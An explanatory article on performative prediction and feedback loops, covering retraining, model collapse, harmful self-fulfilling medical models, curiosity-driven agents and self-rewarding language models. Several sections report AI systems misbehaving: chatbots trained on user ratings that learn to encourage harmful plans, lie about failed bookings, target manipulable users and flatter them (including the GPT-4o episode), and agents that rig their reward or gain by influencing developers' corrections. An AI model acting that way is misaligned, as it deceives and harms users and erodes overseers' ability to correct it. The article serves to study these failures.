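Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. They fit a new model to the data that arose under the old one, deploy it and repeat. Once a model is performatively stable, retraining returns the same model, because no other model better fits the data that arises under it.

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that results from deploying it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

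A stable model can be a poor one. Suppose a bank lends to applicants who all look alike. It charges a low interest rate if it forecasts a default risk below 20%, and a high rate otherwise. At the low rate 10% of borrowers default, and at the high rate 30% do. If the bank starts with a forecast of 25%, it charges the high rate, sees 30% default and raises its forecast to 30%. That forecast stays exactly right, so it is stable, even though only 10% would default at the low rate.

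A forecast of 10% would also have come true, with a third as many defaults. But the bank's records seem to rule it out, because 10% is far too low for borrowers who pay the high rate. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers because the data that arise there don't refute the model.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can check stability using only the deployed model's data. Checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

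A forecaster can lower its loss by making outcomes more predictable, so the forecast with the lowest loss isn't necessarily the one that matches the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin has a 62% chance of landing heads if the forecast is 50%, and each further percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by a quarter of a point. A forecast of 66% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 66% of the time, and its average squared error is 0.2244. The optimal forecast is 74%, which has an average squared error of 0.2212 even though the coin then lands heads only 68% of the time. Exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more one-sided, which lowers the loss by more than the forecast's inaccuracy raises it.

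If the influence is stronger, the stable forecast can have the highest loss. Suppose the coin is fair when the forecast is 50%, and its chance of heads moves 0.8 percentage points for every point the forecast moves. Retraining then moves any forecast towards 50%, where the average squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 100% would make the coin land heads 90% of the time and reduce the error to 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example, in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Whether that is bad for anyone except the forecaster depends on what the coin represents. If it represents voters' opinions, for example, the forecast with the lowest loss is the one that manipulates them most.

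Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, consider a forecast that affects both the average outcome and its spread. They calculate that if raising the forecast by one unit raises the average and the standard deviation by 0.5 each, retraining settles on a model with twice the lowest possible loss. They also show that if every round uses the same limited number of new records, the models keep fluctuating around the stable point and never settle on it.

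### Does retraining settle at all?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Under similar conditions, that model is also close to the optimal one. But *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls these assumptions about the model's influence "patently false in practice". One reason is that people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold, so a tiny change in the prediction can cause a large change in the outcome.

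Some US school districts predict which students will graduate and help those at risk. Suppose a school tutors students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 80%, and that similar students graduate 90% of the time with tutoring and 60% without it. If the forecast is 60%, the students get tutoring and 90% graduate. Retraining on that result raises the forecast to 90%, so the tutoring stops and only 60% of the next class graduate. The forecast is wrong by 30 points every year, and no single forecast would match the graduation rate it leads to.

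Farina and Perdomo solve this by choosing at random between several models. The school could forecast 79.9% for two thirds of its students, picked at random, and 80% for the rest. Overall, 80% would graduate, and no single forecast would fit the records noticeably better. They prove that for convex losses such a stable mixture always exists, however the predictions affect the outcomes. In the worst case, finding one with high accuracy takes a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters. They note that a large platform may manage only a few dozen deployments a year.

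The school's forecast is now right on average, but a third of the students miss out on tutoring that would have raised their chances from 60% to 90%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect them, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

### Does retraining find the better item?

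Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a model in which the average outcome for an item is

s + β × forecast.

The stable signal s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the forecast, such as the time people would spend on a video because of its quality. β measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Retraining replaces each forecast f with s + βf. If β is between −1 and 1, the forecasts converge to the value at which f = s + βf, which is s/(1 − β).

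Suppose a short clip has s = 1 minute, with β = 0.8 because the platform plays it automatically when its forecast is high. A lecture has s = 3 minutes, with β = 0 because its viewers look it up by name. The platform starts with forecasts of 1 and 3 minutes. People then watch the clip for 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 minutes, which becomes its new forecast after retraining. The next three rounds raise the forecast to 2.44, 2.95 and 3.36 minutes, so the clip now ranks above the lecture. The clip's forecast eventually approaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 minutes, while the lecture's stays at 3.

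Both final forecasts come true, but the weaker item ranks first. The error in the clip's forecast falls by a fifth every round, from 0.8 minutes to 0.33 by the time the clip has overtaken the lecture. A developer who watches only this error would see steady improvement while the ranking gets worse.

This reversal depends on the two items having different values of β. If β is the same for all items, every final forecast is the item's s multiplied by the same factor, so the forecasts rank the items correctly. With β = 0.8 for both, the forecasts would be 5 and 15 minutes.

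Hardt's main result extends this to feedback of any strength. If β is 4, ordinary retraining makes the forecasts grow without limit. Hardt therefore adds a penalty for large forecasts, so that retraining minimises the average of

(forecast − outcome)² + δ × forecast².

Each round now replaces f with (s + βf)/(1 + δ), and the forecasts converge to s/(1 + δ − β) whenever 1 + δ is greater than |β|. With β = 4 and δ = 8, the clip's forecast settles at 0.2 and the lecture's at 0.6. Both the order and the ratio are correct, and they would be even if the platform had started with the clip far ahead, because each round multiplies the effect of the starting forecasts by 4/9.

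If only the ranking matters, the developer can instead rescale all the scores to a fixed overall size after every round. Hardt proves that the scores then converge to the right proportions for any positive common β, unless they start exactly opposite to the stable signal. Even if a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. On this view, strong feedback need not ruin the system if the developer regularises or rescales.

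The method recovers the proportions but not the outcomes. With β = 4 and δ = 8, people watch the lecture for 3 + 4 × 0.6 = 5.4 minutes, nine times its forecast. Despite this large prediction error, the ranking is right, unlike in the first example, where the error was zero.

The penalty can also help when β differs between items, but Hardt doesn't claim that it always restores their order. In the first example, the clip's forecast becomes 1/(0.2 + δ) and the lecture's becomes 3/(1 + δ), so the lecture ranks first for any δ above 0.2. But if the clip's stable signal were 2.9 minutes instead of 1, δ would have to exceed 23. A developer who doesn't know the values of β can't tell how large the penalty needs to be. If they chose δ to minimize prediction error on the platform's own data, they would choose δ = 0, because both forecasts then come true.

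Comparing how much the forecast changes between early rounds of retraining gives an estimate of β. The clip's first three forecasts were 1, 1.8 and 2.44, so the forecast rose by 0.8 and then by 0.64, which gives β = 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8. The stable signal is then 1.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. Hardt shows that this works for each item separately, even when β varies. It requires enough data to make the averages nearly exact, and an environment that reacts the same way each time. It also has to be done before the forecasts settle, because afterwards there are no changes to compare.

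### Models that train on their own output

Generative models also produce data that later models train on, for example when web pages contain text written by a language model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the loss of performance when successive generations of models train on more and more generated data.

Rare content is easily lost in this process. Suppose one story in 1,000 contains a certain word, and each new model trains only on 1,000 stories from its predecessor. Even if every model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first set of generated stories lacks the word. If it does, no later model will produce the word. A test on newly generated stories can't reveal the loss, because those stories lack the word too.

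In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model trained only on its predecessor's stories, the test loss rose from one generation to the next. When each model trained on the original stories plus the generated ones, the test loss stayed level or fell. Performance also declined, though more slowly, with equally large training sets of only generated stories, so the larger amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

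They also proved that in a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while keeping all the data holds the error below a fixed limit. The limit doesn't guarantee that all details survive. In a similar experiment with face pictures, the error still rose slowly even when the originals stayed in the training set, and the generated faces seemed to lose details such as glasses.

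*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in real data reduces collapse for many types of model. How much real data is enough is less clear. In Hardt's analysis, real data serve as the stable signal. If 10% of each new training set is fresh real data, the difference from the real distribution shrinks by 10% per round. If the developer instead keeps all old data and adds a constant amount each round, of which 10% is real, halving the difference eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about 1,000. But Hardt assumes that each model matches its training data exactly, so the analysis leaves out losses like that of the rare word. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that small fixed shares are not enough.

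Models that label data can also raise their own measured accuracy. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier trained to maximize accuracy labels all of them as nurses and is right 67% of the time. If users then post an equal number of new photographs with its labels, 83% of the labels in the combined data are "nurse". The same classifier scores 83% on the combined data, although it still can't distinguish doctors from nurses.

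A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses would keep the proportion at 67% but be right only 56% of the time. The more accurate rule therefore distorts the data more. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if a model's bias differs from its training data's by at most δ, and each round adds m human labels and k model labels, the bias that builds up over any number of rounds is at most δ(m + k)/m. With nine model labels for every human one, the limit is 10δ.

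### A model that scores better while patients die

Doctors often use predictions to choose treatments, and a wrong choice can make the prediction look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the therapy has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so only they continue to get the therapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would help most.

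Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow tumours, 70 survive for six months with or without the therapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with it but only 20 without it. The new rule therefore causes 20 additional deaths and helps nobody live longer. (It does spare the patients with fast tumours the side effects, which a full assessment would have to count.)

The hospital judges the model by its AUC, here the chance that a survivor had a better forecast than a patient who died, with ties counting as half. Before the change, 70 of the 110 survivors had slow tumours, as did 30 of the 90 patients who died. This gives an AUC of

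(70 × 60 + ½ × (70 × 30 + 40 × 60)) / (110 × 90) = 0.65.

Under the new rule, there are 90 survivors, 70 of them with slow tumours, and 110 deaths, 30 of them with slow tumours. The AUC rises to

(70 × 80 + ½ × (70 × 30 + 20 × 80)) / (90 × 110) = 0.75.

The model hasn't changed, but its AUC is higher because the patients with the worse forecast now do even worse, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

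Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if a group of patients has worse outcomes than before. They prove that if a treatment harms nobody, giving it only to patients with a good forecast always makes the model self-fulfilling. This is true whatever the model's AUC on the historical data, so a good result in an earlier validation study does not rule this out. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and some gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

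Doctors do use forecasts this way. For example, the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook.

### When is a rising AUC bad news?

The meaning of a change in AUC depends on the earlier treatment rule and on whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the cases for a simple setting:

| Predicted outcome and new rule | Earlier rule | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
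|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome, such as survival; treat patients with a high forecast | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good outcome, such as survival; treat patients with a high forecast | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad outcome, such as a heart attack; treat patients with a high forecast | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad outcome, such as a heart attack; treat patients with a high forecast | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

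The radiotherapy case is in the first row. In each case, treatment changes for only one group, so AUC rises either because patients with a good outlook do even better or because those with a poor outlook do even worse. If everyone got the treatment before and only patients with a good outlook get it now, the change affects only those with a poor outlook, and a higher AUC means that losing the treatment harmed them. If no one got it before, the same rule affects only patients with a good outlook, and a higher AUC means that the treatment helped them.

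The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, the earlier rule was the same for everyone, and the proportions of the groups stay the same. Hospitals rarely meet these conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging afterwards whether an inadequately tested model may have done harm, not for evaluating new models.

### Calibration before and after

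Calibration, another common measure, gets worse in this case, unlike the AUC. The radiotherapy model's forecasts of 70% and 40% matched the survival rates in the historical data. After the change, only 20% of the patients with fast tumours survive, so the model's 40% forecast for them is 20 points too high.

But calibration also gets worse when a model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on historical data and doctors start to use it for treatment decisions, it stays calibrated only if, for each group of patients,

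- the treatment stays the same, or
- the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

A model that remains calibrated without retraining has therefore not changed the outcomes. This is consistent with the idea of a stable model, whose forecasts come true after deployment, because the theorem concerns a model that fits both the old and the new data, and a stable model has to fit only the new data.

Retraining can also remove the miscalibration that would warn of the problem. A retrained radiotherapy model would predict 20% for patients with fast-growing tumours and be calibrated again. The hospital would keep withholding the therapy from them, so the forecast would keep coming true.

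*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors offer it only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and die. Retrained on those deaths, the model predicts 0%. If the technology later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show it, because none of them get the treatment.

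### Warnings that prevent the predicted event

A useful warning can look wrong because it prevented the event. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure often doesn't fall, so the successful warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

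Suppose the model assigns a risk of 60% to 100 patients and 10% to another 100. Without early treatment, both figures are correct and the AUC is 0.77. If the hospital treats the first group early and only 15 of them have the event instead of 60, the AUC falls to 0.56, not much better than guessing, and the 60% forecast looks four times too high. Yet the model has helped prevent 45 events. This is the last row of the table, and van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model beneficial and self-defeating.

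A hospital that withdrew the model because of its poor AUC would bring those 45 events back. Retraining could do the same, because the new model would predict a risk of 15% for the first group, the rate observed with early treatment. If doctors act only on forecasts above, say, 30%, they would stop treating these patients early, and the risk would return to 60%. As with the tutoring, no single forecast would stay accurate once doctors responded to it.

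Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often doctors follow the model's recommendations. If they usually do, and the recommended treatment is known to work, a drop in accuracy may be a sign of success, though it could also have other causes, such as a change in the kind of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that guidance on medical AI from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency still focuses on monitoring predictive performance.

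### Predicting the effect of the decision

The radiotherapy model predicted how long patients would live under the old rule of treating everyone, but the hospital needed to know what would happen to each patient with and without the therapy. Prediction-under-intervention models estimate both. For the hospital's patients, the correct survival estimates would be 70% either way for slow tumours, and 40% with therapy and 20% without it for fast ones, which shows that only patients with fast tumours benefit.

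The hospital couldn't have learned these figures from its own records, however large, because they contained no untreated patients. Data from hospitals with different practices might provide them, but only if the analysts can fully account for why some patients got the therapy and others didn't. Randomised treatment trials avoid this problem if they are large enough and record the relevant details about each patient.

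Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps once doctors use it by giving it to randomly chosen care teams and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other teams. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is less reliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour randomised trials, but warn that they can be expensive and take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

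## Can a learner raise its score by changing the source of its feedback?

The radiotherapy model got a higher AUC because its use changed what happened to patients, but its training didn't reward it for that. Other learners keep training on a score that their own behaviour affects. They can raise the score by getting better at the task, but also by moving to easier data or making their judge more lenient.

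### Agents that seek the predictable

Suppose the hospital robot's reward is minus the surprisal of each picture from its camera. Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the robot's model gave to that picture. In the busy lobby eight scenes are equally likely, so even a perfect model has a surprisal of 3 bits. In an unlit cupboard every picture is black, and the surprisal can fall to zero. The robot can get the highest possible reward by staying in the cupboard permanently.

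Critics raised this problem, known as the dark-room problem, against the free-energy principle, which explains the behaviour of living things as the minimisation of surprise. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation. Friston, who developed the theory, replies that surprise depends on the animal's model, so an animal that evolved to expect rich surroundings finds a dark room surprising and leaves. Thornton objects that if the theory lets an animal have any expectations whatsoever, it becomes true by definition.

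Friston's reply works for a robot only if something besides the robot's recent data fixes its expectations. Suppose one picture in the first 1,000 was black, so the model gives black pictures a probability of 1/1,000. The cupboard has a surprisal of 10 bits, and the robot does better in the lobby. But if the robot spends 1,000 more pictures in the cupboard and refits its model to the whole log, half the log is black. The cupboard's surprisal is now 1 bit and the lobby's is 4. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points out that animals also have expectations that don't adapt in this way, such as not being dehydrated.

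*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) describes the same failure in a small maze where nothing moves except the agent. An agent that minimises surprise ends up standing still and never looks for the exit. This objective works well in a second grid, where the agent must catch butterflies that move at random.

### Agents that seek the unpredictable

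Many exploring agents have the opposite reward and earn more when their predictions are wrong. This is a form of curiosity, because errors tend to be large in places the agent hasn't yet learned about. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on this reward alone, without game points. The agents still scored more points than random play in 70% or 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on how they processed the images.

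When outcomes are random, a model can keep making prediction errors even after it has nothing left to learn. If a television switches to one of 16 channels at random, even a perfect model has a surprisal of 4 bits at every switch. A new room, by contrast, is surprising only until the model has learned it. An agent rewarded for surprise can therefore get more reward by watching the television than by exploring, which is called the noisy-television problem.

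Burda and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents with only this reward did not find the room in any trial. Agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the room consistently after long training.

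One remedy is to predict only those features of the scene that the agent's actions affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this makes the agent ignore a television that flickers by itself, but not one it can control with a remote. An older remedy, from 1991, rewards a fall in the prediction error instead of the error itself. The agent then gets no reward for watching random channels, because its model can't improve at predicting them. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a new version of this idea and still calls robust exploration near such distractions an open problem.

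*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets an agent switch between seeking and avoiding surprise. It favours whichever objective makes the variety of situations the agent meets differ most from what random actions would produce. This comparison matters because prediction error alone is ambiguous. A robot can have a low error because it has learned to predict the hospital or because it stays in a cupboard, and a record of where it went would distinguish the two.

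### A worse forecast that improves the score

A learner that can't move may still be able to make its data easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its readers or by driving away the unpredictable ones. Performative prediction also covers such effects, but Krueger and colleagues asked which training methods lead a learner to exploit them.

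In the simplest test, a learner forecasts two random numbers at every step. Both have a mean of zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But whenever the second forecast is above 0.5, the first number is exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both variances are otherwise 1. Forecasting zero for both numbers then gives a total expected squared error of 2. Keeping the second forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the first number's error of 1, so the total falls to about 1.25.

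Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because each update reduces the error at the present step, where a forecast of 0.5 is worse than zero. Population-based training often failed it. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner whose second forecast happens to exceed 0.5 gets a lower error and is more likely to be copied. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying. The scoring rule was the same throughout, so adding a selection step was enough to change the learners' behavior.

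A second test used a game in which cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. The agents' objective counted only the present reward, so they should never have cooperated. A standard policy-gradient method passed, but population-based training again often failed. Q-learning involved no selection between learners, yet it failed in three of five runs, cooperating in 80% to 90% of rounds. The agent mostly repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the reward for cooperating in the previous round. This made cooperating look about as good as defecting in its log.

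Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, except in some small populations with very frequent copying.

In a simulation of a news recommender, showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came less often. Population-based training reached higher accuracy sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more. Even among recommenders with the same accuracy, those from population-based training had changed readers' interests more, though only when accuracy was above 60%. The simulation assumes that readers respond to articles in these ways, so it can't show how strong the responses are on a real news site, but it does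 show that a developer would have to track the audience as well as the accuracy.

### Language models that train on users' ratings

A language model can also judge itself by voting on its own answers, or people can judge it. Chatbot developers, for example, can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users at almost no cost, and a chatbot can raise its ratings by being more useful to those users or by influencing them.

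Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round the model talked to users played by other language models, received their ratings and trained on them. There were four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy talk, users wanted support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs again, and rated the model well if it encouraged them.
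- In booking, a tool failed out of the user's sight, and users gave bad ratings if the model mentioned the error.
- In advice, users were unsure about a harmful act, and going through with it put them in a better mood for later ratings.
- In politics, users liked agreement with their views.

Within a few rounds the model learned to encourage the plans, report bookings it hadn't made, leave out the risks of harmful acts and agree with extreme opinions. Its reward rose throughout. Tests with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results.

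Real users would not all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

Such targeting is rare, so it is easy to miss in a small sample of conversations, and a standard benchmark may contain no manipulable users. Williams and colleagues ran two benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they like to hear) and one for toxic language. Training on ratings often left the scores unchanged, even when all users were manipulable. When 2% of users were manipulable, the therapy model scored the same as before training.

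Two attempted remedies had side effects. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the benchmark scores. When a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling. Language models that reviewed conversations like those in training recognised open encouragement of harm but could miss subtler steering.

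These experiments had no real users, and Williams and colleagues call the advice scenario unrealistic. The experiments show that training can find and exploit a weakness in the ratings, but they don't show how many people have that weakness.

A milder version has occurred with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training models for Meta's chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would react with a heart. In a randomised test with at least a million prompts per version, the most strongly optimised model received 28% more hearts than the baseline but scored 16% lower on helpfulness, as rated by a separate model trained on expert judgments. It also said "bye" four times as often and asked half as many follow-up questions, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat.

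Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave. But those versions hadn't trained on the predictor, and it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. The developers could therefore forecast hearts well without knowing whether the answers had improved.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 because the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

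Offline evaluations of the finished model were also generally positive, and the people who tried it in A/B tests, which compare versions on separate groups of users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' positive response.

An A/B test is normally good evidence because it compares real users under both versions, but OpenAI measured the outcome with ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns. If people give higher ratings to a chatbot that flatters them, flattery inflates the ratings in both the reward and the test, and adding more users to the test doesn't remove that bias.

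Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the New York Times reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic, and that the version won its A/B tests because users came back more often.

The cause of the behaviour is less certain than the sequence of events. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer account, it offered an early assessment, suggesting that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the effect. It also mentioned ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations as a factor in some cases. OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without the ratings,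 which would have shown how much they contributed.

The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April update came later, so it can't have caused these early signs of trouble.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and try some models with volunteers first. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

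### When can an agent profit from steering what it learns?

Some agents learn what their reward should be while they act, for example by asking people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when such an agent can gain by influencing the answer. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10 and success as a doctor only 1, because the banker's goal is easier to achieve.

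Let h be everything the agent has done and observed, and P(R | h) the probability that the learning process then gives to reward function R. The process is uninfluenceable if a fact about the environment μ determines the reward, and the agent merely finds out about it:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The process has a weaker property, unriggability, if, from any point onwards, the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The agent then can't, on average, push the result in a chosen direction.

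If the parents always agree, the child gets the same answer from either one, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the child has an even chance of either career no matter which parent it asks. The process is then unriggable, but the child's choice of parent still determines its career whenever the parents disagree. If the mother is certain to say banker and the father is certain to say doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

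A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that lowers its score under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for asking the mother. It still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point for asking the father. But asking her lowers the banker score from 10 to 9 and the doctor score from 1 to 0. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that any riggable process can produce one if the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

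They also trained agents in a small grid where money lies one step to the north and a stethoscope one step to the south. Each step costs 0.1. In one version, the agent has learned that both parents would say doctor if asked, but the learning process gives each career a weight of one half until the agent asks. The agent therefore avoids both parents and takes the money, scoring 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9, although it earns −0.1 by the doctor standard. An agent that accepts the parents' view without having to ask takes the stethoscope and scores 0.9, which is much lower even though it does better by the doctor standard.

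An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. The chance that it is rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

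A learner can raise its score by changing the source of its feedback if it is scored on feedback it can still influence. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago has a fixed goal. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. A chatbot's user ratings are like the second envelope, because the chatbot talks to users before they rate it. Armstrong and colleagues show how to construct uninfluenceable learning, which prevents this by using what someone would have written in an hour if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but this doesn't raise its score, because its own note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

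This is difficult because designers have to define the hypothetical case in advance, and the agent has to estimate an answer that nobody wrote. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can change it while it runs. An agent that its developers can correct may therefore gain by influencing their corrections.

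## What happens when a language model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

The usual way to train a language model on mathematics requires an answer key. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares their final answers with the correct one, and the training method makes the successful solutions more likely. Answer keys are expensive, and for the hardest problems nobody may know the answer. In 2025, several research groups therefore replaced the key with a vote among the model's own answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, repeat four steps:

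1. The model writes many solutions to the same question, for example 64.
2. A program reads off their final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. Every solution with this answer gets a reward of 1, and every other solution gets 0.
4. The training method makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

This majority-vote reward can work because the most frequent of many answers tends to be right more often than a single answer. But the reward measures only agreement, and the model's own answers determine the majority, so the model can earn more reward by giving the same wrong answer more often.

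### A question with two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability p. In each round it answers three times. If all three answers agree, the average reward is 1. If they split two to one, which happens with probability 3p(1 − p), the average reward is 2/3. The expected reward is therefore

1 − ⅓ × 3p(1 − p) = 1 − p(1 − p).

The average reward rises from 0.76 to 0.91 as the model's accuracy falls from 40% to 10%. It is also 0.91 at an accuracy of 90%, so a developer who sees only the reward can't tell a very good model from a very bad one. With two possible answers, all three rewards are correct if the majority is right, and wrong otherwise. The share of correct rewards therefore falls from 35% at an accuracy of 40% to less than 3% at 10%.

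Training moves the model in exactly this direction. Let z be the model's internal score for the right answer relative to the wrong one, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). REINFORCE, a basic training method, changes z in proportion to the reward times the slope of the log-probability of the answer given. That slope is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the average push on z, which has two parts:

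- The model gives the right answer with probability p. This answer gets a reward unless both other answers are wrong, so it contributes p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²].
- The model gives the wrong answer with probability 1 − p. This answer gets a reward unless both other answers are right, so it contributes −p(1 − p)[1 − p²].

Together they give

p(1 − p)[p² − (1 − p)²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below, so it makes the more common answer even more common. It is +0.048 at an accuracy of 60%, −0.048 at 40%, and −0.072 at 10%. With a step size of 1, about 22 average updates lower the accuracy from 40% to 10%. The push fades only when nearly all the answers agree.

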